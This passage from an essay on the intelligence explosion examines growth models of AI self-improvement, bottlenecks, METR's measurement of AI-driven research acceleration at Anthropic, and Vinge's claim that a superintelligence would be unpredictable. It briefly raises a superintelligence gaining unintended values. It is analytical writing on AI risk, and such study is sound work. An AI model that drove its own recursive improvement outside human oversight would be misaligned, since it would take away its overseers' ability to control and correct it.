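If C stays fixed, growth is hyperbolic whenever λ is greater than β. If β = 0.5, for example, a fixed human staff produces slower-than-exponential growth. AI researchers with λ = 0.7 produce hyperbolic growth, even though ideas are just as hard to find as they were for the human staff. With λ = 0.4, growth is again slower than exponential.

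Chip capacity doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 would have grown about three million times, and sustaining that pace took an eighteenfold increase in research effort. If chips had been able to do the research themselves, with effort growing in step with capacity, the same growth in capacity would have brought three million times as much effort. Progress would have accelerated enormously, at least until a shortage of factories slowed it. In Bostrom's terms, the effort needed to add one unit of capacity fell by a factor of roughly 165,000, so the corrected figures for hardware are still closer to the first column of his table than to the third. Thorstad's conclusion that growth on Bostrom's model would not even be exponential therefore depends on his separate claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware.

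Drug research has no such feedback loop, because a new drug can't do the research for the next one. Whether AI improves itself explosively depends on whether each discovery adds enough research capacity to outweigh the greater difficulty of the problems that remain. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), these two effects may be nearly in balance for AI software.

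### Whether copies of one researcher add up

The claim that more efficient software provides more research labour assumes that a thousand copies of an AI count as a thousand researchers. Ord calls the result a labour explosion, since the model adds workers without making them smarter. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI could also try to make itself smarter.

Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, thinks the standard model wrongly assumes that more researchers can make up for less ability. It implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and he likewise doubts that many copies of a weak AI could replace a strong one.

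When Kirk-Giannini announced his paper with Davidson on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter objected that each human researcher brings new ideas and training, whereas AI copies are identical. Kirk-Giannini asked readers to imagine duplicating Ava, a talented researcher at a top laboratory. He argued that the copies would bring nothing new at first but could retrain and develop new ideas. A company that hired the same number of extra engineers would get less talented recruits on average, because the pool of talent is limited. He concluded that research effort would grow roughly in proportion to the number of copies.

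The commenter agreed about a few Avas but called a company full of them "a literal groupthink factory", where everyone would share the same blind spots. The commenter added that running five copies of a chatbot doesn't make the resulting research ideas five times as good. Kirk-Giannini answered that kind of example by saying that the copies would work on different tasks in parallel, not all try to improve one answer.

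Each of them seems right about part of the work. A thousand Avas could probably fix a thousand independent bugs, but they might all overlook the same promising idea. In Ord's equation, groupthink lowers λ, but growth is still hyperbolic as long as λ is greater than β. If extra copies soon add nothing, λ is close to zero, and growth is no more explosive than with a fixed staff.

### Bottlenecks and physical limits

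If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work without limit, but not the remaining tenth, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster. Thorstad, who takes this point from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, thinks that self-improvement will run into many such bottlenecks. Better hardware, for instance, requires people to mine materials and build factories, and nobody can make all of that work thousands of times more efficient overnight.

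Tadepalli's model of AI research has bottlenecks built in. Some tasks only humans can do, and as AI takes over the others, the human researchers concentrate on what is left. Even with unlimited AI labour, the most that this can multiply the research output of the human team is

(1/(1 − α))^(1/(1 − σ))

where α is the share of tasks AI can do. σ measures how far extra work on some tasks can make up for too little on others, as when careful analysis saves an experiment. If it can't make up for it at all, σ is zero, and automating 90% of tasks gives at most a tenfold increase, as in the algorithm. Tadepalli uses σ = 0.61, which raises the limit to about 370 times. At 99% automation it is more than 130,000.

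In Tadepalli's model, AI never takes over every task, yet an explosion can still occur if the human share of tasks shrinks fast enough and the supply of AI labour grows fast enough. A bottleneck that AI removes after a year or two only delays the explosion, but a permanent one caps research output and prevents it. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so it cannot show that those shortages are temporary.

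Physical limits are permanent by definition. Thorstad points out that transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that packing them more tightly risks overheating the chip, and that a new chip plant costs billions of dollars. He expects any path to better AI to run into such constraints eventually.

Chalmers agrees that there are limits but sees little reason to think that human brains are near them, since it would be a surprising coincidence if evolution had just reached them. Even if the best possible algorithms were hardly better than ours, greater speed could make AI far more capable. He thinks a being that achieved in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years would be at least as far beyond us as we are beyond dogs. By Vinge's standard, though, a mind that was merely faster would be only weakly superhuman, and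 people could in principle follow its work afterwards.

Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks the time each round of self-improvement takes will probably limit AI before it runs out of room to improve. In his analysis, AI's capability can become infinite by a particular date only if the time per round shrinks towards zero fast enough. If every round takes at least a day, only finitely many rounds can happen before any date, and finite gains from those rounds can't produce an infinite total. An AI agent can already rewrite the software around it in seconds, but better training methods take months, and a successor to the most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades.

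He therefore expects growth to speed up as AI takes over the research and shortens the loop. Once the loop can't get any shorter, he expects growth to settle into an exponential at machine speed and later level off. This path is consistent with all the limits that Thorstad describes and could still carry AI far past humans. Growth could also level off early, because the type of chip or algorithm in use, or a lack of training data, may impose a ceiling well below any limit on intelligence itself.

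### A thousand times more intelligent

Thorstad also denies that intelligence grows as fast as the hardware behind it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, which he expects many readers to find implausible. He cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved only linearly. If that is generally true, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

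Part of this result depends on the scale. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, which are the logarithm of the odds of winning. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by ten. Ord notes that chess programs that improve steadily in Elo are therefore improving exponentially in odds, and that neither description is the true one. This may not apply to proteins or the weather, but it weakens the claim that performance in general is linear.

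Thorstad challenged his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. One candidate is an AI model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it completes 50% of the time, measured by how long they take skilled humans. According to Tadepalli, the time horizon has doubled every four to seven months on a set of software and research tasks. But Ord warns against treating it as a measure of intelligence. An AI with an infinite time horizon would never fail at the kinds of task in the test, yet it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

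The problem with scales also affects Chalmers's argument. A person with an IQ of 140 is not 40% more intelligent than someone with an IQ of 100, because IQ, unlike weight, has no zero or unit in the relevant sense. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), the computer scientist Toby Walsh objected in 2016 that growth which looks exponential on one measure of intelligence may look linear on another. Chalmers's series of constant 10% gains, for example, becomes a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale.

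Chalmers had already conceded that for any measure on which his argument works, there is almost certainly a rescaled one on which it fails. He restricts the argument to measures that match our intuitive sense of what counts as far more intelligent. That restriction is reasonable for comparing a mouse with a human, but intuition is little help in deciding whether one superhuman machine is 10% more intelligent than another, and the proportionality thesis depends on that comparison at every step.

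A forecast that a quantity will become infinite on some date depends less on the choice of scale, because the quantity's logarithm would become infinite on the same date. Even so, the infinity may be harmless. In Ord's example, if the average time a system runs between mistakes rises to infinity, the system has merely reached 100% reliability, which is a finite number on another scale.

Chalmers restated his argument in terms of two abilities, G and H, so that it doesn't rely on intelligence or require a definition of it. G is an ability, perhaps programming, that lets a system create other systems with even more of it. H is an ability that we care about, such as doing science. If G explodes and enough G always brings more H, then H will explode too.

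The argument is weaker in this form because it needs evidence that G and H are linked. When one word covered both abilities, a machine that got better at designing AI seemed bound to get better at everything else. Chalmers calls the link a substantive open question and finds it more plausible for science than for happiness. He also suggests that it could be indirect, since a brilliant designer that is bad at science might still build a machine that is good at it.

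Psychologists find that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, the main reason for speaking of general intelligence. Chalmers warns that the same correlations need not hold in machines. Ord sees a reason for doubt in how companies train AI, because much recent progress has come from tasks where a computer can check the answer, and performance may level off where it can't. An AI could then become superhuman at writing and testing software, including the software for its own successors, without becoming comparably better at judging which scientific questions are worth asking.

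## How far AI is speeding up AI research

Riemer and Peter are right that a model with fixed parameters cannot make itself smarter, but companies now use such models in research on their successors. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by the economists Whitfill and Wu (2025), mentions a small example. AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that Google DeepMind built on a language model, discovered algorithms that cut the training time of language models by 1%. This slightly sped up the training of later models without changing the model inside AlphaEvolve.

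A saving of 1% would not start an intelligence explosion. Whether one could start depends on how strong the loop has become since then and how strong it would have to be to keep accelerating by itself.

### When research pays for more research

Most attempts to measure the loop start from the equation that Ord used:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

Here R is the combined research output of people and machines, which replaces the research labour in Ord's version, and δ is a constant that sets the units. If researchers duplicate enough work to bring λ down to 0.7, doubling R speeds up progress by only 62%. Whenever β is above zero, constant research effort brings a smaller percentage gain each year.

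Economists combine these exponents into one number, the returns to research, which is how many times performance doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose that 100 AI researchers do all the work on a fixed stock of chips, and that it took 100 researcher-years to develop the technology they run on. Each time total effort doubles, the company installs the improvements and can run more researchers on the same chips. Here is how long each doubling of effort takes if nobody duplicates any work:

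| Doubling | Researcher-years needed | Returns of 0.5 | Returns of 1 | Returns of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 200 | 17 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Third | 400 | 24 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| Fourth | 800 | 34 months | 12 months | 6 weeks |

Every doubling needs twice as much work as the one before. With returns of 1, the number of researchers also doubles, so each doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. With returns of 2, the number quadruples and each doubling takes half as long as the last, which is hyperbolic growth. With returns of 0.5, the number grows by 41% and progress slows.

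### Tadepalli's two conditions

In Tadepalli's model, research has to pass this test for both efficiency and capability. Efficiency is the amount of research that AI can do with a given amount of computing power on tasks it has already mastered. Capability is the share of research tasks that it can do at all. If only efficiency improves, AI labour keeps growing, but progress is limited by the tasks that humans still have to do. Improving only capability spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. An explosion on fixed hardware therefore needs returns above 1 on both, and the lower return determines its speed.

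Tadepalli estimates the efficiency returns by comparing two growth rates. By his estimates, the efficiency of AI doubled about 1.33 times a year, while the research staff of the leading laboratories doubled about 1.24 times a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives returns of 1.07, which means that each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. AI must become at least twice as efficient to supply the next doubling of research effort.

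Capability is harder to estimate because nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli infers it from the time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. He assumes that an AI can do every task shorter than its horizon and no longer ones. He calculates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs humans. He credits only 46% of the horizon's growth to better software. The rest came from larger training runs, which would not be possible if hardware were fixed. The resulting capability returns are 3.45.

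Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input at random from a range of plausible values.

| | Best estimate | 95% interval | Simulations with returns above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both at once | – | – | 49% |

An explosion occurred in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose and on data from before AI did much of the research.

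The uncertainty comes mostly from how fast efficiency improves. One study of the prices of openly available models found that the computing power needed to reach a fixed score on a science test fell 3.2-fold a year. Another, which counted only improvements that work equally well in small and large models, implies a gain of less than 10% a year. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

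Time horizons hardly affect this result, although they get far more attention than efficiency. Tadepalli assumes that the horizon doubles every 131 days. On his best estimates, the doubling time could lengthen to about fourteen months before capability became a tighter constraint than efficiency.

The model's omissions could bias it in either direction. It leaves out shortages of chips for training and experiments, as well as the effect of an AI with better research judgement than any human. It treats such an AI only as a more efficient worker on tasks that people can already do. The model also doesn't describe what would happen after full automation.

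### Whether experiments hold research back

Testing an idea in AI research usually requires training a model, which takes chips. A large AI workforce could make rapid progress on the chips it already has if careful thought can replace some experiments. Otherwise, most of that workforce would be waiting for chips to become available.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing from the records of OpenAI, DeepMind, DeepSeek and Anthropic. The elasticity is above 1 if the two can easily replace each other and below 1 if they can't. To estimate it, they looked at how each company's mix of staff and computing power changed between 2014 and 2024 as computing became cheaper relative to wages.

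The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and computing is 2.58 in a model that counts raw computing power, so the two appear to be good substitutes. In a model that counts experiments close to the size of the best current AI, the estimate is −0.10. Economic theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that no amount of thinking can make up for a missing experiment.

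The two models disagree because a single calculation became much cheaper while a large experiment became much more expensive. Over the same period, the companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. If they were buying calculations, they were shifting their spending toward something that had become cheaper, as one would expect if computing can substitute for researchers. If they were buying experiments, they spent more on them even though their price had risen faster than wages, so presumably they could not do without them. In that case, Whitfill and Wu conclude, an explosion on fixed hardware is implausible. It would require better algorithms to make further progress so much easier that even a constant human staff could set off an explosion.

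Their data cannot settle the matter, because they had only 27 yearly observations and no direct figures for research computing. They assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite a later estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year and final training runs only 10%. Even a badly wrong ratio would not bias the results if the true ratio had stayed constant, but there is little reason to think it did.

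### How much each better model adds

Cunningham, Whitfill, Wu and colleagues ask how much more research a company gets done when its model improves by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that merges the results of many tests. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. This approach is meant to avoid the question of how people, AI and chips combine.

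They calculate that each point has to raise research productivity by at least 15% for progress to accelerate without more people or chips. Historically, doubling the efficiency of training algorithms has added about 4.5 points, which at 15% each would roughly double research effort. Since algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been tripling every year, doubling the effort is about enough to produce the next doubling of efficiency, and a gain of more than 15% per point would make progress accelerate.

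Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is about 9% per point, and conclude that progress was not yet sustaining its own acceleration. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, when studies had not shown that AI made engineers any faster. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9% for each of the 16 points.

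An average like this can hide a recent change. If the first eight points had added nothing and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, each of the last eight would have added 19%, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain from each point has been rising.

However, they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR (2026) also found in May that a survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports was weak evidence, because the sample was small and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Even an accurate answer would show only how much faster people work, and people are just one input to research.

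### METR's investigation at Anthropic

Surveying staff is a poor substitute for measuring how fast the models improve, which METR tried to do in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), with far more access than outsiders usually get. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

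METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

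When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models.

The result also depends on models the public can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that a single jump in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview appeared, could explain the public models' results, with progress at the usual pace before and after. That explanation is much harder to defend when Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

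METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power was not the explanation. But readers can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report and, as METR disclosed, removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

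Whether the speedup is slightly below or slightly above two matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a threshold. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version of that report had a central estimate just below two but called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators, but the uncertainty is too wide to tell whether the true figure is above or below two.

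### Why so much AI work only doubles progress

Anthropic's figures for AI's contribution look much larger than a doubling. In June, Tom's Hardware reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its software. By the company's count, code per engineer in the second quarter of 2026 was about eight times the 2024 level. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

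Writing code is also only part of research. Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright divided the company's model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it takes, and rated how far AI had automated it. Tadepalli describes the method but could not use the data because the company published only totals. The commentator Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. This implies that people still led most of it in November 2026.

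Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how a huge increase in labour can shrink to a doubling of progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the hidden evidence. Her calculation has four steps:

1. Models improve because of better algorithms and because of larger training runs. If only the algorithms come faster, they have to come about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra allows for uncertainty by using 2 to 3.
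2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips grows no faster than before, the increase in labour has to be the square of the increase in discoveries, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the necessary increase in labour keeps growing. After several months, she puts it at roughly 10 times.
4. Anthropic's staff informally report that the company's internal models speed them up about 12 times, which is close to that.

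The agreement in the last step is weaker evidence than it looks, because it relies on the kind of self-report that METR distrusts. The calculation also assumes that labour and experiments matter equally. If experiments were as hard to replace with labour as in Whitfill and Wu's more pessimistic result, more labour alone could not have doubled progress. METR's finding is therefore some evidence against that result, provided that AI caused most of the speed-up.

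Cotra sees the size of the labour increase as a sign of how powerful AI already is. The increase also shows how much labour further acceleration could require. By her rule, each further doubling in the pace of discovery takes four times as much labour, even before ideas get harder to find. AI can supply that much labour if models keep getting cheaper to run, which depends on Tadepalli's efficiency returns.

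### Longer tasks and poorer judgement

METR measures time horizons by timing skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, giving models the same tasks, and fitting a curve to the results. A model with a four-hour horizon still fails about half of the tasks that take skilled people four hours, so it cannot simply replace a person for an afternoon.

Progress on these tasks has sped up. Tadepalli gives METR's doubling time as 196 days for 2019 to 2025, compared with the 131 days since 2023 that he uses in his model. A self-reinforcing loop should shorten the doubling time, but larger budgets and better training methods could too.

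METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added tasks that take people far longer than the original ones. Some AI abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

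The update also included work that a computer cannot mark, and models did worse on it. Newsroom America describes two examples. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. It also asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people.

One cause of the lag is reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful attempts. It works well on tasks whose results a computer can check quickly and reliably, such as writing a program that has to pass tests. It is much harder to apply to choosing a research direction, which may take months to prove right or wrong. Epoch AI, the research institute behind the capabilities index, likewise found that acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that other fields may not have seen the same speed-up.

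One result on research judgement is more favourable to AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Picking the next step in a project may be easier than inventing a test that experts want to use. If so, AI could speed up most of a project while people still decide which projects to start.

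Benchmarks may also exaggerate what models can do in ordinary research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on test scores with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the test scores implied that AI could complete tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google found. The task length OpenAI measured also grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Tadepalli's estimate of the returns to capability depends on that growth rate, so it is probably too high if Naam is right. But it would have to fall by more than two-thirds before capability replaced efficiency as the bottleneck.

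### Why the acceleration may not sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues define acceleration as self-sustaining if it would continue with no additional people or computing power. Nobody has observed AI research under those conditions. In recent years, the leading laboratories' staff has grown two- to threefold a year, and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. METR may be right that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause Anthropic's speed-up, but the speed-up might still have required the growth that was already under way.

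If training runs stopped growing, much of the progress in AI algorithms might stop too, because many algorithms help only in large runs. Tadepalli cites a study that traced a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Improvements that depend on scale accounted for a factor of 2,700, and all other improvements for a factor of only about 2.6. Cunningham and colleagues suggest, more hopefully, that researchers looked for algorithms suited to larger runs because they expected runs to grow. With fixed hardware, they might have found different ones.

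Part of the recent acceleration also comes from changes that can't continue for long. In July 2026 OpenAI said the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. Once that share exceeds 1%, it can't grow a hundredfold again, because it would have to pass 100%.

Gains from speeding up one part of the work can run out too. Anthropic regularly tests how much its models can speed up a piece of training code. According to Tom's Hardware, the speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. If such code accounted for half the cost of training a model, even an infinite speed-up could only halve the total. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of progress a growth spurt. It ends when the parts AI has not improved make up most of the cost, unless AI learns to improve those as well.

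Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is probably the best evidence that the current speedup will continue for a while, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks.

Acceleration could also continue without passing the fixed-hardware test. Better models bring in revenue, which pays for more chips, which are used to train still better models. Cunningham and colleagues expect such economic loops to be slower than software ones because they depend on building things. Local opposition alone led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

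## What singularity forecasts predict and how the dated ones have fared

Forecasters of chips, revenue and the pace of AI research assume that people can still work out roughly what will happen next. If Vinge's event-horizon claim is right, people will lose this ability once minds smarter than ours exist, so a forecaster could give a date for the first such mind but say nothing useful about the years after it.

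### Predicting a smarter mind

The usual argument for the claim is a proof by contradiction, which steven0461 (2012) sets out in *Event Horizon Thesis*, a page on the wiki of LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI. Suppose you could always predict what a superintelligence would do. You could then do the same things yourself, so you would be a superintelligence too. Since you aren't one, you can't always predict it. Vinge's claim that you can't foresee anything after a superintelligence arrives needs a further step, because this argument shows only that you can't predict everything it does.

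That step fails for chess engines such as Deep Blue, Yudkowsky's example. A novice who can guess 30% of an engine's moves would guess all forty moves in a game about once in 10²¹ games, but can still be almost certain who will win. Yudkowsky calls this Vingean uncertainty. As a program gets stronger, we become less sure of its exact moves but more sure of the outcome.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* compares two chess opponents to show what a novice knows when playing Deep Blue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, the novice assigns a probability to every legal move. If there are twenty and the novice has no idea which is best, each can get 5%. The second opponent, RandomBlue, is a program that draws its moves at random from those probabilities. The novice's forecast of the next move is the same for both opponents, but the novice expects to lose to Deep Blue and to have a decent chance against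 RandomBlue.

A surprising move also means different things in the two games. If Deep Blue plays a move you thought unlikely, your chances have probably fallen, because it must have found a better move than the best one you saw. The same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. You know that Deep Blue chooses moves because they help it win, and no list of probabilities for its next move includes that fact.

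Predicting the outcome is easy in chess because Deep Blue's programmers chose its goal and a game can end in only three ways. People might not know a superintelligence's goal. Arbital suggests that they could still infer something from what it built, just as someone who found superconducting cables in an alien machine could guess that they carried power efficiently without knowing what the power was for. Such inferences are useful but limited. Even someone who is sure that a game will end in checkmate knows little about where the other pieces will stand, and a similar forecast about a superintelligence would tell people little about what life will be like afterwards.

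### What Vinge's critics thought they could predict

In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) collected comments on Vinge's idea from researchers and science-fiction writers, along with Vinge's replies. He also opened a two-week debate on the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of technological optimists. The critics in Hanson's collection mostly objected to Vinge's claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable, whereas most people Vinge had talked to over the years doubted that a machine could ever equal a human mind.

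The physicist Michael Nielsen thought that people could predict what is likely, though not certain, in a world with superintelligence. In the same way, before the 1996 American presidential election, there was good reason to think Bill Clinton was much more likely to win than Bob Dole. Nielsen started with the laws of physics. However clever a mind is, it almost certainly can't send a signal faster than light, and it can't copy an unknown quantum state. Physicists proved the second limit in 1982 from facts known since the 1920s, so people may find more such limits without discovering new physics.

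Vinge agreed that Nielsen had named goals that even superhuman minds could not reach. But such limits rule out very little that matters to most people. Nielsen was not sure how much anyone could say about politics or economies after superintelligence, and pointed out that people already forecast these badly.

Bostrom, who also contributed, argued that if several independent superintelligences competed, we could use economic reasoning to predict some of their behavior. He also expected a superintelligence to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. However, he suspected that there might be no competition, because a single superintelligence might come to dominate. Predictions based on competition and selection would then be much weaker, since a mind without rivals does not have to be efficient to survive.

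For that case, Bostrom also suggested predicting the outcome by asking who is likely to build the superintelligence and what they want. If its creators give it their values and it keeps them, the world will eventually look the way those values require. Bostrom allowed that a serious mistake could give it values nobody intended. That exception looks bigger now than it did in 1998, because companies train their models rather than writing goals into them line by line. He also allowed that it might be very hard to calculate which arrangement of matter best serves a given value, or to imagine what living there would be like.

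The philosopher Max More predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". He thought a superintelligence would be slowed down because it would need money and would have to work with companies and people who moved at their own pace. Vinge still thought the transition would be extremely fast, though he hoped for a slow one because it would be much safer. If More is right, people would have time to correct their forecasts during the transition.

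Vinge had compared humans facing superhuman minds to goldfish facing humans. The programmer Hal Finney (1998) considered a similar comparison with insects and thought it left some room for prediction. An insect's instincts contain a crude model of the world that also works on humans. A butterfly flies away from large animals, which helps it escape a child with a net, and lice have lived off people for a very long time. Humans might likewise correctly predict a few simple things about superhuman minds while understanding almost nothing of what they think. However, lice adapted to their hosts through natural selection over countless generations, and insects' instincts did not prepare them for insecticides.

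Vinge admitted that he had only an intuition, not a decisive argument, against the view that humans could understand higher minds in a general way. By the end of the debate, he claimed only that superhuman intelligence could plausibly arrive within some years and that the progress it brought would be "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier advances. Hanson then gave up, saying that as far as he could tell, Vinge only meant that "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

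The milder claim fits better with the rest of what Vinge wrote, though it is much weaker than the claim that nothing past the singularity can be foreseen. In 1993 Vinge asked whether people could guide events so as to survive, and compared them to someone who starts an avalanche and has some control over its path. Bostrom noted that this makes sense only if people can foresee some consequences of their present actions. Vinge also described the later world in some detail, saying that minds would share thoughts far faster than speech allows, and would copy and merge parts of themselves.

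### Popper's older barrier

In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, the philosopher Karl Popper argued that the future course of history is unpredictable, even without superhuman minds. He reasoned that history depends heavily on the growth of knowledge, and that no scientific method can predict what people will come to know, because anyone who fully predicted a discovery would already have made it. Naimisha Forest's blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* gives the example of the internet. If someone in 1957 had clearly understood how it would work, it would have been part of the knowledge of 1957.

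*Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) illustrates Popper's argument with Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population growth would soon lead to mass starvation. Malthus reasoned from the science of his day and could not know what people would later learn about farming and birth control.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* points out a logical gap in this argument. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that nobody has yet, then nobody has it by definition, but this doesn't prove that there will be any. The objection is correct but changes little in practice, since hardly anyone doubts that there will be unexpected discoveries, and the article itself accepts that as a good bet.

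A stronger reply to Popper is that a forecaster can describe what an invention will do long before anyone knows how it will work. At the start of the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to make one, and Good and Vinge predicted superhuman machines in the same way. The date is harder to predict because it depends on discoveries that nobody has made. This may be why Vinge and Kurzweil both relied on the steady improvement of computer hardware, which let them give a date without knowing what the missing ideas were.

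Popper's barrier has always been there, and AI would bring it closer. If AI made discoveries ten times as fast as people do now, the next two years would hold as many surprises for forecasters as twenty years do today. Hanson's image fits this better than Vinge's wall. He thought our view of the future fades into "a fog of possibilities", as it always has, and faster discovery would thicken the fog. AI would add a new kind of barrier only if people still could not understand its discoveries after it had made them. Popper's argument gives no reason to expect that, because it concerns what people can know before a discovery is made.

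Popper also claimed to have a formal proof that no scientific predictor, whether a human or "a calculating machine", can predict its own future results. If the proof is sound, even a superintelligence could not foresee where its own science would lead. But the proof does not rule out predicting the results of a simpler mind. A superintelligence might foresee much of what human scientists would have discovered without it, even though humans could foresee very little of what it would discover.

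He did allow predictions of what will happen under stated conditions, such as the effect of a tax cut on an economy. Bostrom's predictions about competing superintelligences are of this kind, since he doesn't predict whether the conditions will hold.

A forecast can also change the conditions it depends on. McDonough's example is Marx, whose books showed capitalists how to head off the revolution he predicted. Warnings about superintelligence might similarly lead governments to prevent it. Vinge doubted this because he thought each advance in automation brings such a large military and economic advantage that a country banning it would only ensure that someone else got it first.

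### What would count as a test

On the strong reading of the event-horizon claim, anything could happen after a smarter mind arrives. The claim would fit both a world that changed beyond recognition and one that stayed much the same, so the only checkable parts of the forecast are whether and when that mind arrives.

Forecasters could test the milder claim, that the future becomes harder to foresee, without agreeing on when the singularity began. Each year they could record predictions for one, two and five years ahead, and compare them with a simple rule such as extending the latest trend. If Vinge was right, the period over which good forecasters beat the rule should shrink as AI improves.

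People disagree about whether the singularity has already happened or ever will. In the 1998 debate, Damien Sullivan argued that it had happened, or was under way, because companies were building things such as the Boeing 747 that no single person fully understands. Michael Lorrey thought it would never arrive, because people would see further ahead as they became smarter, and the horizon would always stay in front of them. Vinge listed "doesn't happen (or is not recognizable)" as a single possible outcome. He also recalled someone at a 1982 AI conference who thought one gentle version had happened centuries ago. No observation would have shown which of these views was right.

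### The dated forecasts

Four authors gave dates that are clear enough to score, at least in part.

| Forecast | Event | Date | What would settle it | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Ultraintelligent machine | By 2000, "more probable than not" | A machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity | Missed |
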